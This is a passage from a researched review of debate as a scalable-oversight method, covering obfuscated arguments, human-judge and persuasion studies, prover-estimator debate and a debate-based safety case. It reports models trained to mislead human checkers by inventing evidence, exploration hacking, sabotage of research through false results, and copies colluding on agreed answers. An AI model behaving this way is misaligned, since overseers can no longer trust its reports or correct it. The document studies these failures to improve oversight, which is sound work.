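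Human verdicts are slow to collect. Michael and colleagues, with a team of 19 people, took from February to August 2023 to collect 413. The 100-step training run by Wells and colleagues used 51,200 verdicts. Most of what researchers know about human judges therefore comes from studies that didn't train the debaters.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Before language models could debate well, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how dishonest debaters won debates about physics puzzles by avoiding precise answers, or by making a vague statement and later claiming it had meant something else. New rules dealt with both tricks. Each side had to break its case into separate claims, and the debate continued on one disputed claim. A debater could also question a saved copy of the opponent that didn't know what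 had been said since, which made it risky to change the meaning of an earlier statement.

The new rules did not eliminate obfuscated arguments, in which a long chain of plausible steps leads to a false conclusion. Both players know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its prime factors. Suppose the liar says that it is prime and argues in two steps, first that it has no prime factor below some number *X*, and then that it has none above *X*. At least one step must be false. The honest player knows this but can't say which, because anyone who could reliably choose the false step could also find the factors. The honest player can offer a proof that the quick tests are reliable, but the liar then replies, as the honest player did, that one of the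 steps must be wrong and it is hard to say which.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, who could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The physics debates had no such clue, and they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. A liar picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar argues that this claim implies the answer, then supports the claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, some of the claims are false, though the liar doesn't need to know which, and the rest of the argument can depend on them.

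Spot checks help little, because if one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 at random will find it 2% of the time. The judge also can't identify the liar by the length of an argument, since honest arguments can be long too. One honest argument about physics had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. At the points where that argument ended, the players' estimates differed by at most about four percentage points, with the honest player nearly certain and the liar giving 96%. But if 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 29%. A liar can therefore also defeat a sound argument by casting slight doubt on every step.

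Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument only if it is short enough for the players to find a flaw, or robust enough to still hold despite a few flaws. The 2018 theorem that debate can reach PSPACE assumes players with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano think that debate between efficient players reaches only the class MA, which roughly covers problems whose solutions have proofs that a fast checker can verify with the help of random choices.

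A better judge wouldn't solve this problem, because the honest player has nothing specific to show the judge. In self-play, long arguments could win about as often for the wrong side as for the right one, so training would give the players no incentive to argue for the truth. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later designed prover–estimator debate to reduce this danger.

### Debates about stories

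Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) measured whether arguments help people answer questions from QuALITY. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, they hired 14 writers to defend right or wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds to search the story and choose between two answers.

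In about half the questions, one wrong option had both misled hurried readers and seemed the most tempting to careful readers. On these questions, judges' accuracy rose from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3% when they also saw the quotations, but adding the arguments didn't improve it further (71.7%).

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether debate helps judges when another writer adds a counterargument to each argument. The researchers kept the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw the arguments and counterarguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. With only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

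Michael and colleagues then found the positive result of 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy (*p* = 0.04). Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. They give three reasons why their result may differ:

- Their judges couldn't search the story, so they had to rely on the debaters.
- Judges could question the debaters and ask them to address particular points.
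- A judge could always ask for another round, so a lie in any speech risked exposure in the next. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds.

The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotations, while Michael and colleagues tested whether debate is better than consultancy. No group in the 2023 study saw only quotations, so both results could be true. Debate had the advantage even though it showed judges less of the story, an average of 3.5% of the text compared with 5.8% for consultancy. Khan and colleagues later found that people also judged debates between models well, with 88% accuracy.

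Accuracy alone hides a problem with people's confidence. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% immediately scores −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so people would have scored better by ignoring the consultant and saying 50%. The debate average is low for judges who were right 84% of the time because the score punishes confident mistakes. Giving the correct answer a probability of 1% costs 6.6 points. When judges were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right 88% of the time.

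If rewards depend on a judge's confidence, as Radhakrishnan's do, human judges like these would give roughly one in eight of the largest rewards to the wrong side.

### Beliefs that people bring to the debate

People often have opinions on real questions before a debate begins, which they don't have about an unfamiliar story. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that judges would side with what they already believed. Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 online participants, who each took part in only one session.

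The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments. Participants first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it funded research into them but gave up because they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn, after which participants chose again. In the consultancy condition, one copy defended a single statement and answered the judge's questions.

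Two other groups read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with other people or with two models. Those verdicts provide more evidence on debate itself.

| What judges heard | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong judges corrected | Right judges misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51% | 49% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |
| Debate | 92 | 41% | 58% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
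| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52% | 63% | 21 of 61 | 7 of 66 |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 | 50% | 54% | 18 of 52 | 14 of 53 |

A consultant moved people toward the wrong answer about as often as toward the right one, and raised their average confidence from 57% to 73%. In the main debate group, accuracy rose by 16 points, a significant gain (*p* = 0.028). The other two debate groups improved by less, and neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, debate corrected 35% of the judges who started out wrong and misled 16% of those who started out right. Accuracy rose by about 10 points overall, which is a better estimate of the effect than the main group's gain.

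Debate reduced the bias from judges' earlier beliefs but didn't remove it. In the main group, accuracy rose after the debate from 62% to 70% among judges with the correct general belief, and from 20% to 44% among those with the mistaken one. An accuracy of 44% would still favor debaters who defended the mistake, but this subgroup had only 45 people, so the true rate could easily be above one half.

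The results for model judges are more mixed than the study's title suggests. With no belief planted in the prompt, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models started far more accurate than the people, probably because their training data included the facts, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy. Planting beliefs in the prompt put GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro near 50% at the start, and debate then raised both by 7 to 10 points.

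The human result has limits too. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. No group answered twice without reading anything, which would have shown how often people change their minds by chance. One debater could also cite Concorde's first commercial flights while the other insisted that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and the judge had no verified evidence to settle the dispute. This may be why accuracy was so much lower than the 84% in the story debates, where judges could trust the quotations.

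### Lapses of attention

Some of human judges' errors look random. Michael and colleagues reviewed the roughly 25 debates that judges got wrong, counting more than one cause for a debate where needed. The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of these debates and misread the question in 17%. In 33%, the judge ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing sides, which left no chance for a reply. The researchers suggest requiring another round in both situations.

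Judges also differed in skill. The two best made no mistakes in 36 debates, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Among the online judges in the single-turn study, those who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others, although the correlations were weak (0.15 to 0.43). Choosing judges by how well they do on questions with known answers should therefore prevent some errors.

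Voting should remove more error. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took the majority verdict. After the debate, these groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. If three judges are each right 59% of the time, roughly the average for readers of these debates, and their errors are independent, their majority is right 63% of the time. The result is consistent with independence, but 72 groups are too few to establish it. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63% beforehand and 62% afterward.

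The number of debates needed for training depends heavily on how accurate the human judges are. If all their errors were random, the earlier formula, 1/(1 − 2*e*)², would apply. Training with judges who are right 84% of the time would then take about 2.2 times as many debates as training with perfect judges, rising to about 40 times as many if the judges were right only 58% of the time.

These errors remain random only if the debaters can't cause them. A judge is more likely to miss the honest debater's clear argument among ten distracting ones, and a debater trained to win could learn to add those distractions. None of the debaters in these studies had trained on human verdicts, so the judges may have erred less often than a trained debater could make them err.

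### The number of claims

Large experiments on AI persuasion suggest what a trained debater might exploit. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analyzed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

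The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research each and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers moved people 6.9 points, and AI beat them by 5.9. In another experiment, AI raised more money for a charity than canvassers from a firm that had spent years collecting for it.

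AI's persuasive advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

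Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the participant's impression that the persuader had lied. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 participants and checked 466,769 claims. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive and prompting up to 27%, but where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced accuracy.

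The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), thinks it is good news that people respond to facts, because reality limits what anyone can reasonably claim. But that limit is weak when the listener can't tell which claims are false.

Judges in the single-turn story experiment were also persuaded by longer arguments and more quotations. Every ten extra words in an argument raised the share of judges who chose its answer by 1.2 percentage points, and every extra quotation raised it by 4.2 points. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so length did not indicate which answer was right.

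### What an opponent changes

The persuasion experiments can't show how often such a judge would reach a wrong verdict. People heard only one side, whereas in a debate both players can make many claims, and if those claims only make each side more persuasive, their effects cancel out. The questions were also about policy, where a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake.

An honest player may not be able to cancel out a liar's claims if a false claim is quicker to make than to refute. Suppose each player has 100 words. A liar can make ten false claims of ten words each, but if each refutation takes 30 words, the honest player can answer only three, leaving seven unanswered. A word limit reduces the total number of claims, but refuting each one still takes three times as many words as making it.

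The way people judge lies works against a debater who makes many false claims. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote against any player caught lying. Michael and colleagues didn't require this, but their judges usually turned against a debater after the opponent exposed an obvious lie. If one exposed lie is enough to lose, ten false claims give the honest player ten chances to win. But this depends on the judge recognizing when a lie has been exposed. Sometimes a dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one had lied, and sometimes an honest debater misread the story and made a real mistake.

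The experiment by Carro and colleagues allows a more direct comparison because the same model argued alone in one condition and against a copy of itself in another. When it argued alone, it misled 44% of the judges who had started with the right answer. With an opponent, the figure was 11% in the main debate group and 26% in the worst of the three debate groups. One-sided experiments therefore probably exaggerate how easily a debater could mislead people, although even the 11% figure comes from a model that had never been trained with human judges.

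### Training on what people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied training without an opponent in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers. In one version, the reward came from a second model that imitated the human verdicts Khan and colleagues had collected. Hired readers then had three minutes to check each answer, with access to the whole story.

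The model's answers were hardly more accurate after training, but readers approved them more often. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model had learned to invent evidence or quote selectively.

Wen and colleagues found a similar change with computer programs. In a pilot study, people who checked programs usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten students then had ten minutes to check each program. Training the model raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points without a matching gain in the programs' correctness, and the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

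Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused these changes. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and repeated one of the experiments and found no support for the original conclusion. In the LessWrong version, they say they don't question the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

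The criticism weakens the case that ordinary training produces misleading models, but it has less bearing on how well people checked the answers. When the model had learned to satisfy a flawed reward, readers accepted about two thirds of its wrong answers, even though they could search the story themselves. However, they had little time and no critic to tell them which passage to read.

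## Proposed rules that tolerate a judge's errors

Theorists have tried to design debates in which a judge needs to check only one small claim and an honest player can win without finding the exact flaw in a false argument. These rules work well when judges are inconsistent or short of time. They help much less when judges are consistently wrong about something, because a debater can learn to steer the argument toward that subject.

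### A single step for the judge to check

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier ones it relies on. Alice wins if the step is correct; otherwise Bob wins. The number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

"Doubly efficient" means that the honest player and the judge can both work quickly. If solving a problem takes *T* steps, the honest player needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps to win the debate, which isn't much more than solving the problem takes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest player has a winning strategy even if the dishonest player has unlimited computation.

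But Alice, the honest player, must also present the argument in steps that people could check themselves, given enough time. Both players have to predict what people would say about each step, since real people examine only the one in dispute.

### Judges who disagree with each other

People give different answers to many questions, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a human judgment as a random draw: pick a person at random and ask. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher gives the models instructions for reviewing the published studies, one of which is to leave out any study with clear methodological flaws. The debate then goes like this:

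1. Alice states the probability that a person would call a particular study flawed, say 75%.
2. Each player supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. Adding the two and dropping the whole-number part gives a third number, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either player chose at random, the result is random too, and the other can't rig it.
3. If the result is 0.75 or less, the study counts as flawed and the review goes on without it.
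4. Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks that Alice's probability is wrong. A large number of people then answer that one question, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long review. The theorem therefore requires a limit, *K*, on how sensitive the outcome is to these errors. If no probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer can change by at most *K* times that amount.

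Suppose the instructions call for surveying 100 people, and each answer independently has a 1% chance of being reversed by accident. The share who say yes changes by at most one percentage point on average. But if the instructions ask whether the number of yeses is odd or even, the result is wrong 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to ask for an answer that is so sensitive to small changes in its inputs.

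With a suitable *K*, Alice wins at least 60% of debates about true claims if she is honest, and at most 40% of debates about false claims if Bob is honest. *J*, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, is therefore at least 0.2. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens the gap.

The number of human answers needed to settle a challenge grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, a single challenge would still take about 20 million answers. Those constants are there to make the proof work, and a practical version would need much smaller ones.

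### Mistakes that people share

A larger sample of people doesn't help if most of them are wrong in the same way. The theorem defines the correct result of the review as whatever the instructions produce once people's judgments fill the gaps. If 75% of people would call a sound study flawed, Alice has to report 75%, and she loses if she insists that the study is sound.

Single-step checking can magnify such errors, because a player chooses which step the judge checks. Suppose people consistently misjudge one step in 1,000, and these steps are scattered at random. About 63% of correct arguments with 1,000 steps contain at least one such step, as do about 99% of those with 5,000 steps. A dishonest Bob needs only one to defeat a correct argument. A dishonest Alice can likewise place her false step where people will accept it. An error rate of 0.1% over all possible steps is therefore a poor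 predictor of the error rate in debates between players trained against this judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the problem open and suggest two versions of it. In the first, the judge is wrong about a limited set of questions, which could be any questions. In the second, the questions are random, but the judge's answers to them can be arbitrarily bad. The second version is probably easier for an honest player because the errors are less likely to fall where a liar needs them, though a long argument still gives the liar many chances to find a useful one.

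### Estimating how likely a flaw is

Writing out every step also takes a lot of work. The follow-up, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), compares it to documenting a large program so thoroughly that the text already answers any plausible criticism. The players could instead expand only the disputed part of the argument, but that brings back obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither player can find. The new rules therefore don't require Bob, the critic, to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, and Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely each claim is to be true.

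1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability for each possible answer. Alice earns a small opening reward that depends on how much probability Bob gave to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too low, about right or too high. She also breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can link them, for example by saying that one of two steps is false but he doesn't know which.
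4. The rules compare Bob's earlier probability with the one that his new estimates imply. Alice earns the difference if she named its direction correctly and loses it if she didn't.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. At the last level, the judge rules on the subclaim. Alice earns or loses the difference between the ruling, which counts as 1 or 0, and Bob's probability.

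Bob loses whatever Alice earns, and later rewards carry more weight than earlier ones.

Suppose Alice claims that a medicine works, and everyone accepts that it works if at least two of three trials are sound. All three are sound, and the judge can assess one of them. The opening reward has a weight of 1/4, the comparison in step 4 a weight of 1/2, and the judge's ruling a weight of 1. The table shows Alice's average reward when she plays honestly.

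| Bob's estimates | Opening | Comparison | Judge's ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 100%, each trial 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Claim 40%, each trial 60% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Claim 40%, each trial 90% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

In the second row, Bob says there is a 60% chance that two of the trials are flawed, with any pair equally likely. His numbers are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from the comparison, but the judge confirms a trial that Bob had rated at only 60%. In the third row, he treats the trials as independent and rates them more highly. These estimates imply that the claim is 97% likely, which contradicts his earlier 40%. Bob saves 0.15 at the opening by understating a true claim, but then loses more than that.

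Now suppose that Alice makes a false claim supported by ten necessary steps. One step is false, but neither player can tell which. Under rules that require Bob to name the false step, he would be right one time in ten, and Alice would win the other nine. Under the new rules, he assigns a probability of 0% to the claim and 90% to each step, and says that exactly one step is false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. If she picks a step and says that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero, so Bob can defeat the argument without knowing which step is false.

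### Stability

Bob could use the same estimates against a true argument with ten necessary steps. He gives the conclusion 0% and each step 90%. With the reward weights from the medicine example, he saves 0.25 at the opening, and the judge's ruling costs him only 0.1. Honest arguments therefore have to meet a further condition, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

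P(the conclusion comes out wrong) ≤ ρε

whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may be linked in any way.

For the three trials, ρ is 2. In the worst case only two trials are sound, and a mistake about either one reverses the conclusion, so a 1% chance of error in each trial can produce a 2% chance of error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Overturning a quarter of the supporting studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. In a chain of 30 necessary steps, ρ is 30.

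A conclusion can only come out wrong if at least one subclaim does, so an argument with *q* subclaims is always *q*-stable. What matters is how small ρ is. With *d* levels of subclaims, an honest Alice can count on an average reward of only

1/ρ^(*d*+1)

With four levels, this is 1/32 for ρ = 2, but 1/1,024 for ρ = 4 and 1/100,000 for ρ = 10. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like ρ^*d*. If ρ is as large as *q*, the rules need no fewer debates than choosing branches at random until a debate reaches a flaw.

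The condition therefore effectively excludes arguments that fail if any step is wrong, such as mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with proofs that a computer checks. The players need only one stable way to break a claim down. If they don't know one, Alice will tend to lose even when her claim is true. In the theory, an unstable argument keeps the user from getting a correct answer but doesn't lead to a false one.

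The condition is also easy to get wrong. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability using conditional probabilities. The corrected definition limits the chance of error in each subclaim on its own.

### How far stability protects against a biased judge

The theorem assumes that the judge rules correctly, but the medicine example shows what would happen if the judge made mistakes. Suppose that all three trials are flawed and the judge will wrongly call the first one sound. If Bob gives that trial 0%, Alice picks it, says that his estimate is too low, and earns 1, which is four times what she could count on for a true claim.

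Bob can protect himself by predicting the judge's rulings. He gives the first trial 100% and the others 0%, which still implies that the medicine doesn't work, so Alice earns nothing. This defense fails if the judge is wrong about two trials, because estimates that match the rulings would then imply that the false claim is true. Stable arguments can thus tolerate a few consistent mistakes if the estimator has learned where they are, but not a misconception that covers most of the evidence.

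Irving discussed this kind of error in a 2025 note, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper still lists it among the areas that need better protocols.

### From the theorem to a training run

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can hold her reward down without much more computing power than she has. The proof constructs this Bob through a series of corrections that each use the true answers, so nobody could carry out the construction on questions without an answer key. It doesn't show that training would find such a Bob. The limit on Bob's size also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

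The theorem also requires Alice to know the answers to her own subclaims. If she is honest but guesses at them, its guarantee doesn't apply, even if her main claim is true.

The guarantee for these rules applies when Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds a nearly optimal response to it, so ordinary self-play isn't quite the right training method here, either. Updating Bob much more often than Alice might approximate that order of play.

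Developers could use Alice's average reward to check whether training had worked, because if Bob plays well, Alice can exceed a known threshold only by being right on most questions. They can't use the win rate in ordinary debate this way. But Alice's reward could also be high because Bob estimates poorly or the judge is wrong, and a developer without an answer key couldn't easily rule out either explanation.

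Neither paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues includes a training experiment. The rules developers have tried in training are much simpler, such as word limits and an extra rebuttal. Choosing suitable questions for a first test would be difficult. On questions where obfuscation rarely occurs, prover-estimator debate could look no better than ordinary debate even if the theory is right. Irving has commented that oversight experiments since the discovery of obfuscated arguments have been underpowered to detect them, and he hopes for more studies with human participants and for datasets that provoke the problem.

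### What a safety case would need besides debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute work out what such an argument would need if it relied on debate. In their scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research, and the model might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the model only answers questions. Another runs experiments in a data center with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper.

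The developer would have to defend four claims: that training has brought the players close to an equilibrium, that a model at that equilibrium makes mistakes in only a small share of cases, that this share stays small after deployment, and that the setting can tolerate that many mistakes. Better debate rules mainly support the second claim. The other three, and part of the second, depend on conditions the rules can't provide.

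People's judgments must be reliable on the questions that debates lead to. This is a stronger requirement than reliability on typical questions, because self-play changes which questions reach the judge. Buhl and colleagues restrict the model to technical questions without value judgments, where they expect people to have less systematic bias.

The players must also try the strategies that would get them the most reward. Self-play can reinforce only what a player does, so a model might avoid certain good arguments to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. If two copies of a model avoid the same arguments, neither ever has to answer them. One proposed check is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, Bob probably wasn't leaving strong replies unused. The same kind of test exposed KataGo's weakness, but it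 could miss a problem if Bob keeps avoiding the same arguments. Buhl and colleagues list several other ideas and say that they don't yet know how to guarantee enough exploration.

Obfuscated arguments would let dishonest players win at equilibrium, so more training could make the model better at using them. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate to prevent this and accept that the model may give no answer when it has no stable argument.

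Finally, training has to continue after deployment, because a model that was honest in training may behave differently on new tasks, or may have been pretending. Debates would assess all the model's answers and actions, and the developer would regularly retrain it on the results. Suppose a single decision can do at most *m* damage and *k* decisions pass between updates. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned model, could be kept to the order of

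*mk*√*T*

A hundred times as many decisions would then cause only ten times as much loss. But a judge with consistent biases provides an imperfect signal, and longer training gives the debaters more time to exploit those biases. In the Gemini runs without a critic, more training made the answers worse.

The sketch also limits only how often the model is wrong. An error rate of 1% may do little harm if the errors are scattered across many unrelated tasks. But a misconception shared by all the judges would concentrate the errors on one subject, possibly the safety of the company's next model.

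Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case from the sketch today, but they expect research to improve it. The wider goal of aligning superhuman AI is also disputed. In August 2026, Irving debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky began by suggesting that this goal is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving indicated strong disagreement. The safety case sketch makes their dispute somewhat more specific by naming conditions that researchers would have to meet. Methods for guaranteeing exploration and removing shared human errors don't yet exist.

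### Cooperation instead of a contest

All these proposals keep the two players in competition. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that competition is part of the problem, because it rewards persuading the judge. In its method, which borrows from human mediation, two models that have given different answers try to find the crux, the premise or step that explains their disagreement. After each exchange, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The models stop when they agree or after five turns, then a weaker model reads the conversation and gives the final answer.

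Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 multiple-choice questions from three expert-level collections. Exactly one of the two models had initially answered each question correctly. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its original answer throughout. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and the table shows how often they chose the correct answer.

| Models advising the judge | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better adviser alone |
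|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Random guessing between the two proposed answers would have been right half the time, so debate barely helped these judges choose. It did worse than double consultancy, in which the judge read two independent cases. This supports the complaint about contests, at least for weak judges and models not trained to debate.

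Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, with a headline difference of 13 points, but two other results make the benefit of cooperation less clear. With GPT-4o and Claude, double consultancy was more accurate than either interactive method. On average, always accepting the better adviser's first answer would also have beaten disagreement resolution, although a judge wouldn't normally know which adviser was better.

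In tests with GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, disagreement resolution outperformed debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn something from the conflict itself.

Weak judges may do well with disagreement resolution because it leaves them little to decide. The advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. This works if the advisers usually agree on the right answer, but they sometimes agreed on a wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. GPT-4o was especially likely to switch sides, doing so in 86% of its recorded choices. In more than a third of all its recorded choices, it abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

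The method assumes that the advisers follow instructions and reason honestly. Jiang and colleagues say that a fundamentally dishonest model would be a problem for debate as well. They didn't train any models with either method, and training would make the assumption much harder to rely on. A judge who approves nearly every agreed answer has a *J* close to zero, so if the reward were the judge's acceptance, correct agreement would earn hardly more than false agreement. Two copies of a model could then collect the reward by quickly agreeing on any answer. Irving and colleagues rejected shared rewards for honesty in 2018 for much the same reason.
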